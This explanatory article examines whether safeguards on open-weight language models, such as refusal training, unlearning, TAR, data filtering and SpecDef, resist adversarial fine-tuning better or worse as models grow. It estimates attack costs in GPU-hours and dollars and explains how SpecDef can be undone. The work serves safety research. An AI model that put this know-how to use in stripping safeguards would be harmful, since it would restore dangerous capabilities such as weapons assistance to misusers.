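# Does the tamper resistance of open-weight safeguards grow with model size?

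## Safeguards on open-weight models and the question of scale

An open-weight model is an AI model whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Developers often build safeguards into these models by changing their training or weights to keep them from giving dangerous help, such as help with a biological weapon. But anyone who has the weights can train the model further, and enough training undoes the safeguard. Tamper resistance is the amount of that training a safeguard withstands before it fails. Much of the testing so far has used models with fewer than ten billion parameters, but developers release far larger ones. Whether a given safeguard becomes harder or easier to remove as models grow is an open question. It matters because a safeguard that anyone can remove for very little money offers little protection.

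### Weights, tokens and training steps

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. What the function does depends on its N weights, also called parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, the developer starts from random weights and has the model predict an enormous body of text, token by token. The loss measures how bad the predictions were, and is low when the model gave a high probability to the token that really came next. In each training step, an algorithm works out which small change to each weight would lower the loss on a batch of text, then makes all those changes at once. For example, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens.

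Fine-tuning uses the same procedure as pretraining, but it starts from the pretrained weights and uses a much smaller, more specialised body of text. Companies fine-tune to turn a raw text predictor into a helpful assistant. Adversarial fine-tuning uses the same method to undo a safeguard or restore a capability that the developer removed, and there is no mathematical difference between the two uses.

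This hardly matters with a closed model, which the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* defines as one that people reach only through the developer's own interface, so that the developer can see who is using it, restrict it or withdraw it. The developer can also add filters, which are separate programs that read each request or answer and block the harmful ones. They work because every request passes through the developer's computers. Someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model on their own machine and leave the filters out. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call such filters trivial to disable. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* agrees, but says they still have some use against accidents and unsophisticated misusers.

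A developer also cannot take back an open release. In April 2025 OpenAI reverted an update to GPT-4o after outside evaluators found it sycophantic and prone to encouraging self-harm. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month. Any protection for an open-weight model must therefore be in the weights when they are released. They write that an attacker with enough data and enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make this onerous.

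### Families of safeguard

Refusal training fine-tunes a model on harmful requests paired with polite refusals until it declines such requests in general, but it leaves the model's knowledge of the subject in place. Refusal training was the standard safeguard on chat models when *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) described it as breaking down after a handful of fine-tuning steps.

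Unlearning is meant to remove the knowledge after pretraining. A common method is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), introduced by Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Each layer of a model turns every token into a list of numbers, called its internal representation, which later layers build on. RMU picks one random vector and fine-tunes the model so that tokens from text on the target subject all have representations near it, while tokens from harmless text keep the representations they had. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) writes this vector as *c* × **u**, where **u** is a random direction and *c* is a constant that sets how far the vector extends in that direction.

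Tamirisa and colleagues proposed Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) to address this fragility. TAR starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. Each round of training simulates short fine-tuning attacks on the current weights, checks how well the safeguard held up, and adjusts the pre-attack weights so that the same attacks would achieve less. A second term in the objective preserves the model's general abilities. TAR's effectiveness depends heavily on what the training rewards. When it rewarded a high loss for the attacker, the model learned to raise that loss during the attacker's first few steps, but the loss then fell again. Rewarding uncertainty in the model's predictions instead hindered the simulated attacker throughout the attack.

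Data filtering removes text on the dangerous subject from the corpus before pretraining. Document filtering removes whole documents. O'Brien and colleagues built a list of suspect terms and flagged any document containing at least two of them. Their stricter version removed every flagged document, a little over 8% of pretraining documents, while a milder version used a trained classifier to keep some of the flagged documents used late in training. Token filtering targets only the relevant words. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, either replace those words with a placeholder or let the model read them without learning to predict them. They argue for filtering tokens partly by pointing to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that learned some basic French from stray phrases quoted in English documents.

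Suppression during pretraining combines filtering out text on a subject with training the model against some of that text. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) use medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They filter out medical documents, then take one training step on the most medical of them after every 50 ordinary steps. The direction of this step is reversed, which makes the model's predictions on that text worse.

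Refusal training, unlearning and TAR all start from a model that has already learned the subject, while filtering and suppression act as the model is still forming. O'Brien and colleagues open their paper by quoting Jain and colleagues (2023), who found that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying capabilities and mostly adds a thin "wrapper" over them. On that view, a safeguard added afterwards hides a capability that an attacker only has to uncover, whereas an attacker would have to teach the model a capability it never formed.

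Refusal training clearly hides a capability rather than removing it. Unlearning is meant to remove it, but how far it succeeds is disputed. Rathi and Radford, surveying the attacks on unlearning, conclude that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a base model has it. Quick recovery under fine-tuning is decent evidence that the knowledge survived, but not proof, since a capable model might also learn a missing subject quickly from related ones it knows. Suppression may not fit neatly into either category. Glarou and Jaggi suspect that, without filtering, a large model could have enough capacity to retain medical knowledge despite the suppression, in which case the knowledge would only be hidden. Even when a capability never formed, it can still be supplied from outside. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt.

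### Measuring resistance

To compare safeguards, researchers need a number. The cleanest definition treats tamper resistance as a waiting time. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, write it as

τ = the smallest *t* such that E[L(θₜ)] ≤ ε

Here θₜ stands for the weights after *t* updates, L for the loss on the attacker's data, and E for an average over the randomness in the attack. The recovery threshold ε is the level at which the safeguard counts as undone. The step count τ, written S from here on, is infinite if the attack never reaches that threshold.

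The definition holds for one specified attack. For a set of attacks, resistance is the shortest time that any of them takes, because a sensible attacker would choose the fastest. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, fine-tuned the same safeguarded models under several settings and found that the step count for a single safeguard varied many-fold. A published step count is therefore best read as an upper limit on resistance, since someone may yet find a faster attack.

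Researchers also use different thresholds for a successful attack. Glarou and Jaggi count an attack as successful when the model predicts held-out medical text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size, which is full recovery on that measure. Other tests use a score on a multiple-choice exam, often the one from *The WMDP Benchmark*, whose questions cover expert knowledge close to weapons work but are not hazardous themselves. Tamirisa and colleagues instead limit the attacker to a budget, for example 500 steps, and measure how much of the capability has returned by then. This shows only whether S is above or below the budget. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, define tamper resistance as a model's ability to uphold its safety constraints during the attack while keeping its general capabilities, and they monitor the model through the entire run. Such a record is more useful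 because readers can apply any threshold afterwards.

Papers also measure attacks in different units. Some count steps and others count tokens. The UK AI Security Institute counts training examples and estimates that "just dozens" of them undo current tamper-resistant fine-tuning, while Rathi and Radford express the attack as a share of pretraining compute. Casper and colleagues list this variety among the obstacles to rigorous evaluation. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, says in *The Deception Problem* that inconsistent datasets, metrics and configurations rule out clear comparisons between defences.

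A step count alone can be badly misleading. Suppose two laboratories each test a safeguard on the same model, which scored 60% on an exam before it was safeguarded and now scores 25%, the level expected from guessing. Laboratory A trains the model on 2,000 tokens per step, and laboratory B on 32,000.

| | Tokens per step | To reach 40% | To reach 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard A | 2,000 | 1,000 steps (2 million tokens) | 5,000 steps (10 million tokens) |
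| Safeguard B | 32,000 | 100 steps (3.2 million tokens) | 200 steps (6.4 million tokens) |

Measured in steps, safeguard A looks ten times as strong as safeguard B at the 40% threshold and 25 times as strong at the 55% threshold. But a step on a larger batch takes more compute, and compute tracks tokens much more closely than steps. Measured in tokens, B is stronger at 40% and A at 55%. If laboratory A reported only "5,000 steps" and laboratory B only "100 steps", readers would see a fiftyfold gap that is mostly due to unreported differences in batch size and threshold.

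Measuring fine-tuning as a share of pretraining compute can also mislead when comparing models of different sizes, because developers usually train larger models on more text. Glarou and Jaggi, following a common rule, use about 20 tokens per parameter. If a safeguard fell to one million tokens of fine-tuning at every size, that would be 0.05% of pretraining for a model with 100 million parameters, trained on 2 billion tokens, and 0.005% for a model with a billion parameters, trained on 20 billion. The tenfold drop could be mistaken for a weaker safeguard, even though the attacker would need the same number of tokens and about ten times as much compute to process them. When Rathi and Radford report that larger models need less adversarial fine-tuning, they mean less as a proportion of pretraining.

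### Cost as a product of two factors

What an attacker cares about is the bill. Leaving aside fixed costs such as data and labour, the circumvention cost is

C(N) = c(N) × S(N)

where c is the computing cost of one step and S the number of steps to the recovery threshold, both for a model with N parameters. If the number of tokens per step stays the same, c grows roughly in proportion to N. The behaviour of S is the uncertain part. A convenient way to describe it is a power law, S ∝ N^s, which makes the cost grow as C ∝ N^k with k = 1 + s. The step exponent s is then the thing to find out, for each safeguard.

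If S stays flat as models grow (s = 0), stripping the safeguard from a model ten times larger than one already tested takes ten times as much compute, because each step does. If S rises with the square root of size (s = 0.5), it takes about 32 times as much. If S falls at the same rate (s = −0.5), it takes only about three times as much. At s = −1, both models take the same compute to strip, and below that, the larger and presumably more dangerous model takes less.

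These differences matter because attacks are so inexpensive to begin with. Casper and colleagues observe that even an attack of thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* acknowledges that durable safeguards could raise an adversary's costs, but cautions against relying on them in their current state. At the upper end, Tamirisa and colleagues assume that no attacker will spend a significant fraction of the pretraining compute on removing a safeguard, since the attacker could use that compute to train their own model without one.

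A forum post on open-weight safeguards and biological risk called it "anyone's guess" whether tamper resistance rises, stays flat or falls as models grow, though it went on to project the costs of tampering several years ahead. Resistance might fall because larger models tend to learn more from each example, so an attacker would need fewer training steps. But the effect may differ between safeguards. A larger model might make it much faster to restore a suppressed capability but only slightly faster to teach a subject from nothing, or the reverse.

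## What one fine-tuning step costs as models grow

The cost of one step is the easier of the two factors to pin down, because it follows from the arithmetic of training. Engineers measure computing work in floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. For every token, the model multiplies nearly every weight by a number from the layer before and adds the product to a running sum, so each weight accounts for two operations. This forward pass ends in a prediction, and a backward pass then works out how to change the weights. It goes through the layers in reverse and does two calculations in each, both about as large as the forward one. One finds how the layer's inputs affected the loss, which the layer below needs for its own part of the work. The other finds how the layer's weights affected it. That makes four more operations per weight, and six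 in all:

c ≈ 6 × N × B

Here B is the number of tokens in a step. With B fixed, c is proportional to N.

O'Brien and colleagues use the same formula, which they take from Kaplan and colleagues (2020), to calculate the compute used in their own training runs. The formula leaves out the computation that compares each token with earlier tokens in the passage, which depends on the passage's length. In their 6.9-billion-parameter model, with passages of 2,048 tokens, this adds only about 4%. That share shrinks as a model's layers get wider, so the compute per step grows slightly more slowly than N.

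### The price of 10,000 steps

The longest fine-tuning attacks in *Deep Ignorance* ran for about 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, or 30,000 tokens a step. For a model of 6.9 billion parameters, one step takes 6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁴), or about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ operations, and the whole run takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹.

To convert this into money, we need to know how fast the hardware runs and what it costs to rent. AI training runs on GPUs, processors that do many multiplications at once. Nvidia's H100, a common GPU, can in principle do 989 trillion operations a second. Real training runs achieve only a fraction of that, called the utilisation. O'Brien and colleagues averaged 558 trillion operations a second when they pretrained their models, a utilisation of 56%. At that speed, one H100 takes about six hours to do 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations.

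EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two hourly prices: $2.74 from an index of actual transactions in mid-October 2026, and a median advertised rate of $3.53. At these rates, the 10,000 steps would cost between $17 and $22.

That estimate is slightly low. The pretraining runs in *Deep Ignorance* used about 8.3 operations per weight per token instead of six, mainly because O'Brien and colleagues saved memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them during the backward pass, which adds roughly one forward pass. With the same overhead, the attack takes 8.6 GPU-hours and costs $23 to $30. The choice of provider affects the cost more than any of this. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), in its October 2026 update, lists rates from $1.49 to $6.98 an hour.

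The forum post on biological risk estimated the cost of the same 10,000 steps at about $200, some seven to twelve times as much. The post does not show the calculation, but the figure probably reflects the attack time that O'Brien and colleagues report, about 17 hours on two H200s, which are H100s with more memory. That is 34 GPU-hours, which would cost $203 at $5.97 an hour, the price IntuitionLabs gives for H100s reserved in advance from Amazon. If so, most of the gap between $17 and $200 comes from the hours (34 instead of about six) and the rest from a price a little over twice the market rate. Older prices are a less likely cause, since the H100 price was between $2.79 and $2.90 an hour from July 2025 to March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*.

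It is also unclear whether the 17 hours covered one attack or all four that O'Brien and colleagues ran on each model. If it was one, the GPUs ran at about 10% of their peak, which is low but plausible for a short run with pauses to test the model. If it was four, each attack averaged 8.5 GPU-hours, almost exactly the figure calculated above. That match could be a coincidence, because two of the four attacks used a method that needs less compute. But if the 17 hours did cover all four, they cost $200 together at Amazon's rate, or about $50 each.

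An individual could afford any of these costs. They matter more as a baseline for estimating the cost of fine-tuning larger models, where the rule that cost grows in proportion to N needs some qualification.

### Adapters and memory

Full fine-tuning changes every weight. Adapter methods freeze the original weights and train a small set of new ones. Low-rank adaptation, the best-known kind, corrects a d × d weight matrix by adding the product of a d × r matrix and an r × d matrix, where r is much smaller than d. Training then adjusts 2dr numbers instead of d², often less than 1% of the total.

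One might expect the computation to fall by a similar factor. It falls by only about a third. Every token still has to pass through all of the frozen weights, at two operations each. The backward pass still has to carry the error signal down through them to reach the adapters in the lower layers, which takes another two. What drops out is the calculation of how each frozen weight should change. The cost per step goes from roughly 6NB to 4NB, and it is still proportional to N. Adapters make an attack cheaper at every size without changing how the cost per step grows. (They could also change the number of steps, but that belongs to the other factor.)

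The larger saving is in memory. A common recipe for full fine-tuning needs about 16 bytes for each weight: six for two copies of the weight at different precision, two for the direction it should change, and eight for two running averages that smooth out the updates. For 6.9 billion parameters this comes to 110 gigabytes, and an H100 typically has 80. With adapters, the frozen weights take up two bytes each and everything else takes little memory, so the same model needs about 14 gigabytes plus working space and fits easily on one GPU.

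A model that doesn't fit on one GPU has to be split across several. This usually raises the cost, because the GPUs must keep exchanging results and do less arithmetic while they wait. Without that lost time, splitting would add little in itself, since ten GPUs for one hour rent for about as much as one GPU for ten hours. Some providers also rent GPUs only in blocks. The Amazon price above is for a machine with eight H100s at about $48 an hour, and a customer who needs three of them pays for all eight. Memory limits therefore make the cost rise somewhat faster than N, and in jumps. They also make mistakes more expensive. An hour lost to a bug on 200 GPUs costs about $550 at the October transaction price, far more than the whole attack on the small model.

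### Models with two parameter counts

So far we have assumed a dense model, in which every token passes through every weight. Many of the largest open-weight models are instead mixtures of experts. In these, a layer contains many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small component called a router sends each token to a few of them. Such a model has a total parameter count, which covers all of its weights, and an active parameter count, which covers only the weights that a single token uses.

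Mistral Large 4 needs far more memory than its computation per token would suggest. Mistral released the weights in October 2026 and describes it as a model of one trillion parameters. When the preview came out, *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reported that only 49 billion of them are active. The computation per token depends on those active parameters, but the memory depends on all one trillion, because different tokens go to different experts and every expert has to be available.

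The table compares full fine-tuning of four models on the same 300 million tokens, at 56% utilisation and $2.74 an hour. The 70-billion-parameter and dense trillion-parameter models are hypothetical.

| Model | Operations | H100-hours | Computing cost | Memory at 16 bytes per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 6.9 billion | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 6 | $17 | 0.11 terabytes |
| Dense, 70 billion | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 63 | $170 | 1.1 terabytes |
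| Mistral Large 4 | 8.8 × 10¹⁹ | 44 | $120 | 16 terabytes |
| Dense, one trillion | 1.8 × 10²¹ | 900 | $2,500 | 16 terabytes |

By this estimate, 10,000 steps take less computation on Mistral Large 4 than on a dense model with 70 billion parameters. Using the headline figure of one trillion parameters in the formula would overestimate the computation twentyfold. Franzen reports that Mistral trained the model for about two months on 4,000 GPUs of a newer type, which is nearly six million GPU-hours, compared with 44 for the 10,000 fine-tuning steps.

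The $120 is a lower limit, though, and the true cost is probably well above it. Sixteen terabytes would fill the memory of 200 H100s. Even with adapters, the frozen weights alone would fill 25 of them at two bytes per weight. Mixture-of-experts models are also harder to run efficiently on small batches. Each expert processes only a modest share of a 30,000-token step, but the hardware still has to load nearly all the experts. If utilisation fell from 56% to 10%, the cost would rise from $120 to about $670, which is still well below $2,500.

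The gap between the two counts has also been widening. Mistral's previous large model, Large 3, had 675 billion total parameters and 41 billion active ones (Mistral, 2025). From Large 3 to Large 4, the total grew by 48% but the active count grew by only 20%. If this trend continues, the compute needed for one fine-tuning step will grow more slowly than the total parameter count.

Measuring the step exponent is also complicated because it isn't obvious whether the number of steps should depend on a model's total weight count or its active weight count. Total weights limit how much the model can store, which might matter most for a safeguard that hides knowledge, while active weights limit how much processing each token gets. A trend measured on dense models can't settle this, because the two counts are the same in a dense model.

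### Data, expertise and failed runs

Computing is only part of the cost of fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is "not a very large amount" of fine-tuning in absolute terms. They argue that anyone able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment, code and skill to run thousands more at very little extra cost. The table supports this, since another thousand steps on the small model cost less than two dollars. They think good training data may become the bottleneck.

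Li and colleagues reported spending over $200,000 to make the WMDP datasets and exams, and O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP material in their own tests. From this cost, O'Brien and colleagues infer that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars, and find considerable expert help, to assemble a suitable collection. They expect that genuinely dangerous material could be much harder to put together.

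The inference is reasonable but imprecise. Part of the $200,000 paid for exam questions, which an attacker does not need, and Li and colleagues were building a careful research benchmark, not the cheapest dataset that would work. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that nobody understands well how the effort put into a dataset relates to its effectiveness for fine-tuning. Worse data might only require more fine-tuning steps, which are cheap. If so, an attacker could save a lot on data by spending a little more on computing.

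Expertise is the other large fixed cost. Someone has to set up the hardware, write or adapt the training code and notice when a run is going wrong. The forum post calls expertise "a fragile barrier" because AI companies are deliberately building agents that can do machine-learning engineering. It argues that once an agent can handle that work, tamper resistance depends largely on making the attack expensive. The trend is toward such agents. Mistral reports that three weeks of extra training raised Large 4's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of practical work at a computer's command line, from 28% to 41%. Large 4 is open-weight, so an attacker could use it for the engineering work.

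This argument is stronger for engineering than for data. An agent that can debug training code may not know which texts on a specialised subject are accurate and worth learning from. Judging them takes knowledge of the subject, which the attacker may lack and hope to get from the model. Agents may well help gather and sort text too, but their ability to automate engineering doesn't establish that.

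Failed runs are a mixed case. Since the step count for a single safeguard can vary many-fold with the attacker's settings, a first attempt may well not work. The number of attempts needn't depend on the model's size, but the price of each one does. The full cost is then

C = F + m × c × S

where F is the fixed cost of data and expertise and m is the number of runs, counting the failures.

When F is large, model size has almost no effect on the total cost. Suppose data costs $20,000 and the first run succeeds. The attack then costs $20,017 on the 6.9-billion-parameter model and about $20,170 on a dense model ten times larger, which is less than 1% more. With the step count held constant, computing would cost as much as the data only for a dense model of about eight trillion parameters. But an attacker who has bought the data can reuse it on the next model or pass it on. For someone who gets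 the data free and has an agent to do the engineering, F is close to zero, so nearly all of the cost depends on model size.

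## Theory: what sets the number of steps

There is no formula for the number of steps as simple as the one for the compute each step takes. The closest we have comes from optimisation theory, the mathematics of finding a function's low point by repeated small moves. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control* (Rosati et al., February 2026) uses this theory to work out how a safeguard could slow an attacker down. In the results it draws on, the number of steps depends on how far the weights have to move, how sharply curved the loss is, and how low the attacker needs the loss to go.

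### Curvature and the learning rate

Training lowers the loss using its gradient, a list of the loss's slopes with respect to each weight. In gradient descent, the simplest method, each step moves every weight downhill by its slope times a number called the learning rate, η. A higher learning rate moves the weights further per step, but the curvature of the loss limits how high the rate can be.

If a model has a single weight w and its loss is ½Lw², the loss is lowest at w = 0 and its slope is Lw. The constant L is the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes as w moves. One gradient descent step with learning rate η turns w into (1 − ηL)w. A learning rate of 1/L reaches the minimum in one step. Between 1/L and 2/L, each step overshoots the minimum but ends closer to it than it began. Above 2/L, each step ends further away, and training diverges.

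With several weights, the loss curves by different amounts in different directions, and the sharpest curvature limits the learning rate for all of them. In a long, narrow valley with a curvature of 100 across it and 1 along its floor, the learning rate has to stay below 0.02, or the weights bounce ever higher up the sides. At a learning rate of 0.01, which is 1/L with L = 100, each step covers only 1% of the remaining distance along the floor. For a full model, L is an upper limit on the curvature in every direction, and mathematicians call a loss with such a limit L-smooth.

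### Two bounds on the number of steps

The first bound that Rosati and colleagues give is for gradient descent on any L-smooth loss:

k ≥ (L × ‖θ₀ − θ*‖)² / ε²

Here k is the number of steps, θ₀ is the released weights, and θ* is the weights at a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. The double bars denote straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all the weights. The length of the gradient is at or below the threshold ε at least once within k steps.

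The second bound is for Nesterov's method, which adds momentum from earlier steps. It also requires the loss to be convex, which means bowl-shaped, so that every low point is as low as any other:

k ≥ √(2L × ‖θ₀ − θ*‖² / ε) − 1

In this one, ε is the gap between the loss reached and the lowest possible loss.

Both bounds have the standard form. Wright (2025), in *Optimization in Theory and Practice*, derives the first from the guarantee that a step at learning rate 1/L lowers the loss by at least the squared length of the gradient divided by 2L. The total drop cannot exceed G, the gap between the starting loss and the lowest one, so the gradient's length can exceed ε for at most 2LG/ε² steps. Rosati and colleagues then replace G with its largest possible value at a given distance, which is L/2 times the distance squared. The substitution is valid, but it makes the number of steps appear more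 sensitive to curvature, since doubling L doubles Wright's bound and quadruples theirs. Wright's bound for Nesterov's method matches theirs in its dependence on the threshold, with the number of steps growing as 1/√ε.

The "≥" sign means that this many steps are enough, but an attack may succeed much sooner. Wright notes that algorithms often converge much faster than such bounds guarantee, partly because L describes the worst region of the loss and the actual path may run through gentler ones.

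There are also lower bounds. Wright reports that on the hardest convex function with curvature limit L, any method that builds its steps from the gradients it has seen still has a gap of at least 3L‖θ₀ − θ*‖² / 32(k + 1)² after k steps. Nesterov's method guarantees the same gap in at most five times as many steps. The lower bound applies to the hardest function in a class. Chewi (2026) explains in *Lectures on Optimization* that a lower bound only makes sense for a method that must work on many functions, because for any single function a trivial algorithm outputs the right answer immediately. For a safeguard, however, only the loss on the attacker's data matters, and the theory doesn't show that this loss is among the hard ones.

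The two bounds also don't quite measure S. The first guarantees a small gradient, which can occur on a flat stretch where the loss is still high. The second guarantees a low loss only if the loss function is convex, which a language model's generally isn't.

### Geometric decay

Another common assumption, the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, allows for losses that are not convex and still ties the gradient to the loss. It requires half the squared length of the gradient to be at least μ times the remaining loss gap, for some constant μ. The loss then cannot flatten out until it is near its lowest value. In the valley above, μ is 1, the curvature along the floor. If the learning rate is no higher than 1/L, every step removes at least a fraction ημ of the gap:

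gap after t steps ≤ (1 − ημ)^t × initial gap

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance* (Rosati et al., October 2026) uses this bound. Suppose a safeguarded model starts with a gap of 2 on the attacker's data and the attacker needs to reduce it to 0.1. This takes at most 299 steps at ημ = 0.01 and at most 29 at ημ = 0.1. Halving the initial gap to 1 makes much less difference, lowering the bound at ημ = 0.01 from 299 steps to 230.

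If fine-tuning behaves at all like this, a safeguard gains little by making a model start out worse on the dangerous subject and much more by reducing how much each step improves it. That may be why TAR held up only briefly when its training rewarded a high loss for the attacker.

The 299 steps are an upper bound on the attacker's time. If the whole gap in the valley lies along its floor, gradient descent needs only 150 steps, because the distance shrinks by 1% per step and the loss gap, which depends on the distance squared, shrinks by almost 2%. Other losses could fall even faster. Rosati and colleagues state that their result only bounds attack time from above and doesn't certify resistance. A developer who wanted to guarantee that an attack takes at least 299 steps would need a different kind of proof.

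### Where parameter count could enter

N appears in none of these formulas because they assume limits on curvature, combined with convexity or the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. Under these assumptions, the gradient at one point gives a useful direction for all the weights at once. Chewi gives a theorem for the case where we know only that the function cannot change too quickly from one point to another. A method may then have to search something like a grid, so if ten evaluations are enough for one variable, six variables can require a million. With the stronger assumptions, parameter count can affect the step count only indirectly, through the quantities that do appear in the bounds.

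The number of steps depends partly on how far fine-tuning has to move the weights, and this distance could grow with model size or stay the same. If each weight had to change by the same amount at every size, the distance would grow with √N, where N is the number of weights, because there are more changes to add up. If the necessary change per weight shrank as 1/√N, the distance would stay the same.

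It is just as unclear how size affects curvature. Rosati and colleagues prove that L is at least as large as a product that includes the strength of individual weight matrices. Those strengths depend on the architecture and on how the developer trained the model, and the theorem does not relate them to N. Curvature limits the usable learning rate, but so does the noise from estimating the gradient on a small batch, which these bounds leave out.

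Prior knowledge probably matters most, though it has no symbol here. A model that already represents the concepts in the attacker's data starts with a smaller gap and may also close a larger share of it at each step. The second effect matters more in the arithmetic above. Because larger models learn faster, s would be pushed below zero, but experiments are needed to measure how strongly this happens for each safeguard.

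Even with a known trend in curvature, the answer would depend on which bound most closely describes real fine-tuning. Suppose, for illustration, that L halves each time a model grows tenfold, while μ and the thresholds stay the same. The table shows the s that each bound would then imply, first with the distance fixed and then with the distance growing as √N.

| Bound | s, distance fixed | s, distance growing as √N |
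|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, smooth loss | −0.6 | +0.4 |
| Nesterov's method, convex loss | −0.15 | +0.35 |
| Geometric decay, same initial gap | −0.3 | −0.3 |

In the right-hand column, even the sign of the exponent depends on which bound is used. The exponents also describe only upper bounds, and the actual step count could follow a different trend below them. We therefore can't tell from theory alone whether s is positive, negative or zero.

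In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe and reject a model of fine-tuning in which N appears explicitly. They argue that refusal and similar behaviour depends on a small number of sensitive directions among all the ways the weights could move. In the rejected model, an update points in a random direction, so only a tiny part of it lies along the sensitive ones. With the total sensitivity held constant, the expected damage from an update of a given length would be proportional to 1/N. Damage also grows with the square of the distance moved, so fine-tuning that kept going in one random direction would need about 3.2 times as many steps to do the same damage to a model ten times larger. That would make s equal to 0.5, and refusal training would get harder to remove with scale.

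Springer and colleagues call this reassurance false. Fine-tuning updates are not random, and the set of sensitive directions changes as the weights move. They cite experiments in which harmless instruction data sharply reduced refusals within five steps. Their own theory covers training that starts out almost entirely clear of the sensitive directions. The curvature of the fine-tuning loss can still bend the path towards them, and the damage then grows at least in proportion to

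λ × γ² × t⁴

early in training. Here λ is the sharpness of the sensitive directions, γ measures how strongly the path bends towards them, and t is training time. Parameter count has dropped out again. The fourth power also means that the time needed to do a given amount of damage is not very responsive to sharpness. Making λ sixteen times larger only halves it.

When an attacker trains directly on harmful requests, the gradient points into the sensitive directions from the first step, so the training path doesn't have to bend toward them first. The damage then grows with the square of time. The main experiments by Springer and colleagues test whether sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions and whether overlap with those directions predicts which datasets do harm. The overlap measure separated most harmful datasets from harmless ones under full fine-tuning but not with adapters. These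 experiments can't show a trend with size because they cover only two models, with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters, from different families.

### SpecDef: raising curvature on purpose

In the February paper, Rosati and colleagues consider three ways a defender might increase the number of steps. One is to release weights that sit in a dip where the loss is high and gradient descent can't escape. Such dips are rare in deep networks and hard to find, and noisy training can get out of them. Another is to increase the distance to a solution, but pretrained weights already lie close to good solutions for most fine-tuning tasks, and methods that try to push them further away have not worked well. The remaining option is to change the curvature of the loss.

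Rescaling a model's weights can raise its curvature without changing its outputs. Take a model that multiplies its input by two weights, a and b. With a = 1 and b = 1 it returns the input unchanged, and with a = 0.001 and b = 1,000 it does the same. In the second version, a small change to a has a thousand times the effect on the output. The curvature in that direction rises by the square of this, a factor of a million, so the highest safe learning rate falls by roughly as much. Any other weights in the model must use the same low learning rate, so they hardly move.

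SpecDef, short for Spectral Deformation, applies this idea to a language model. A weight matrix stretches its input by different factors in different directions, and these factors are called singular values. Once, before release, SpecDef picks a few layers, multiplies their largest singular values by a chosen number and inserts layers that cancel the effect on the output. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI with about 20 billion parameters, modifying ten layers took less than 15 seconds. On an 8-billion-parameter model, scores on standard tests of general ability changed by no more than one point, even with a multiplier of a billion.

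The geometric bound illustrates the intended slowdown. If the learning rate in the earlier example had to fall by a factor of 10,000, the ceiling would rise from 299 steps to about three million. If the rate falls far enough, the updates become too small to have any numerical effect, and learning stops. An attacker who keeps the rate high enough to learn makes the model diverge instead.

The 8-billion-parameter tests used Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. In one test, the model had first gone through unlearning, and the attacker tried to restore a score of 60% on the biology questions from *The WMDP Benchmark*. Without SpecDef, this took an average of 26 to 120 steps, depending on the learning rate. With a multiplier of 2,500 or more, every run diverged at every learning rate tested. Rosati and colleagues counted a run as diverged once the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts ordinary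 text, had doubled. They treat this as a success for the defender, since the attacker ends up with a damaged model. The biology scores in these runs averaged between 17% and 31%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

SpecDef was less reliable when the attack was meant to remove refusals from the same model. Only some runs diverged at a multiplier of 10,000, but all of them did at a million.

On GPT-OSS-20B, Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned adapters instead of the whole model. The unmodified model took 193 to 580 steps to reach the target score. With a multiplier of 10,000, every run diverged within about ten steps. A multiplier of 1,000 backfired at the lowest learning rate, where the runs ended after an average of 16 steps with a score of 67%, although at least one also met the test for divergence. Rosati and colleagues had expected something like this, because higher curvature comes with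 larger gradients, which can speed up training as long as the steps don't diverge.

SpecDef can work at 20 billion parameters, but the two sets of results can't be used to estimate a step exponent, because the models come from different developers and were fine-tuned with different methods. The defender also chooses the multiplier, so any trend with size would partly reflect that choice. SpecDef also hinders legitimate users, because it obstructs fine-tuning on every subject, including harmless ones.

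The larger problem is that an informed adversary can restore fast training with an amount of computation linear in model size, as Rosati and colleagues prove. Such a defence can multiply the computation an attacker needs by some factor, but it doesn't make that computation grow faster than N. In a test on a 360-million-parameter model, restoring fast training after the strongest modification raised the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. Rosati and colleagues conclude that SpecDef is useful against accidents, such as a user unintentionally removing a safeguard, and against attackers with little skill or money, but they don't recommend relying on it against well-resourced attackers.

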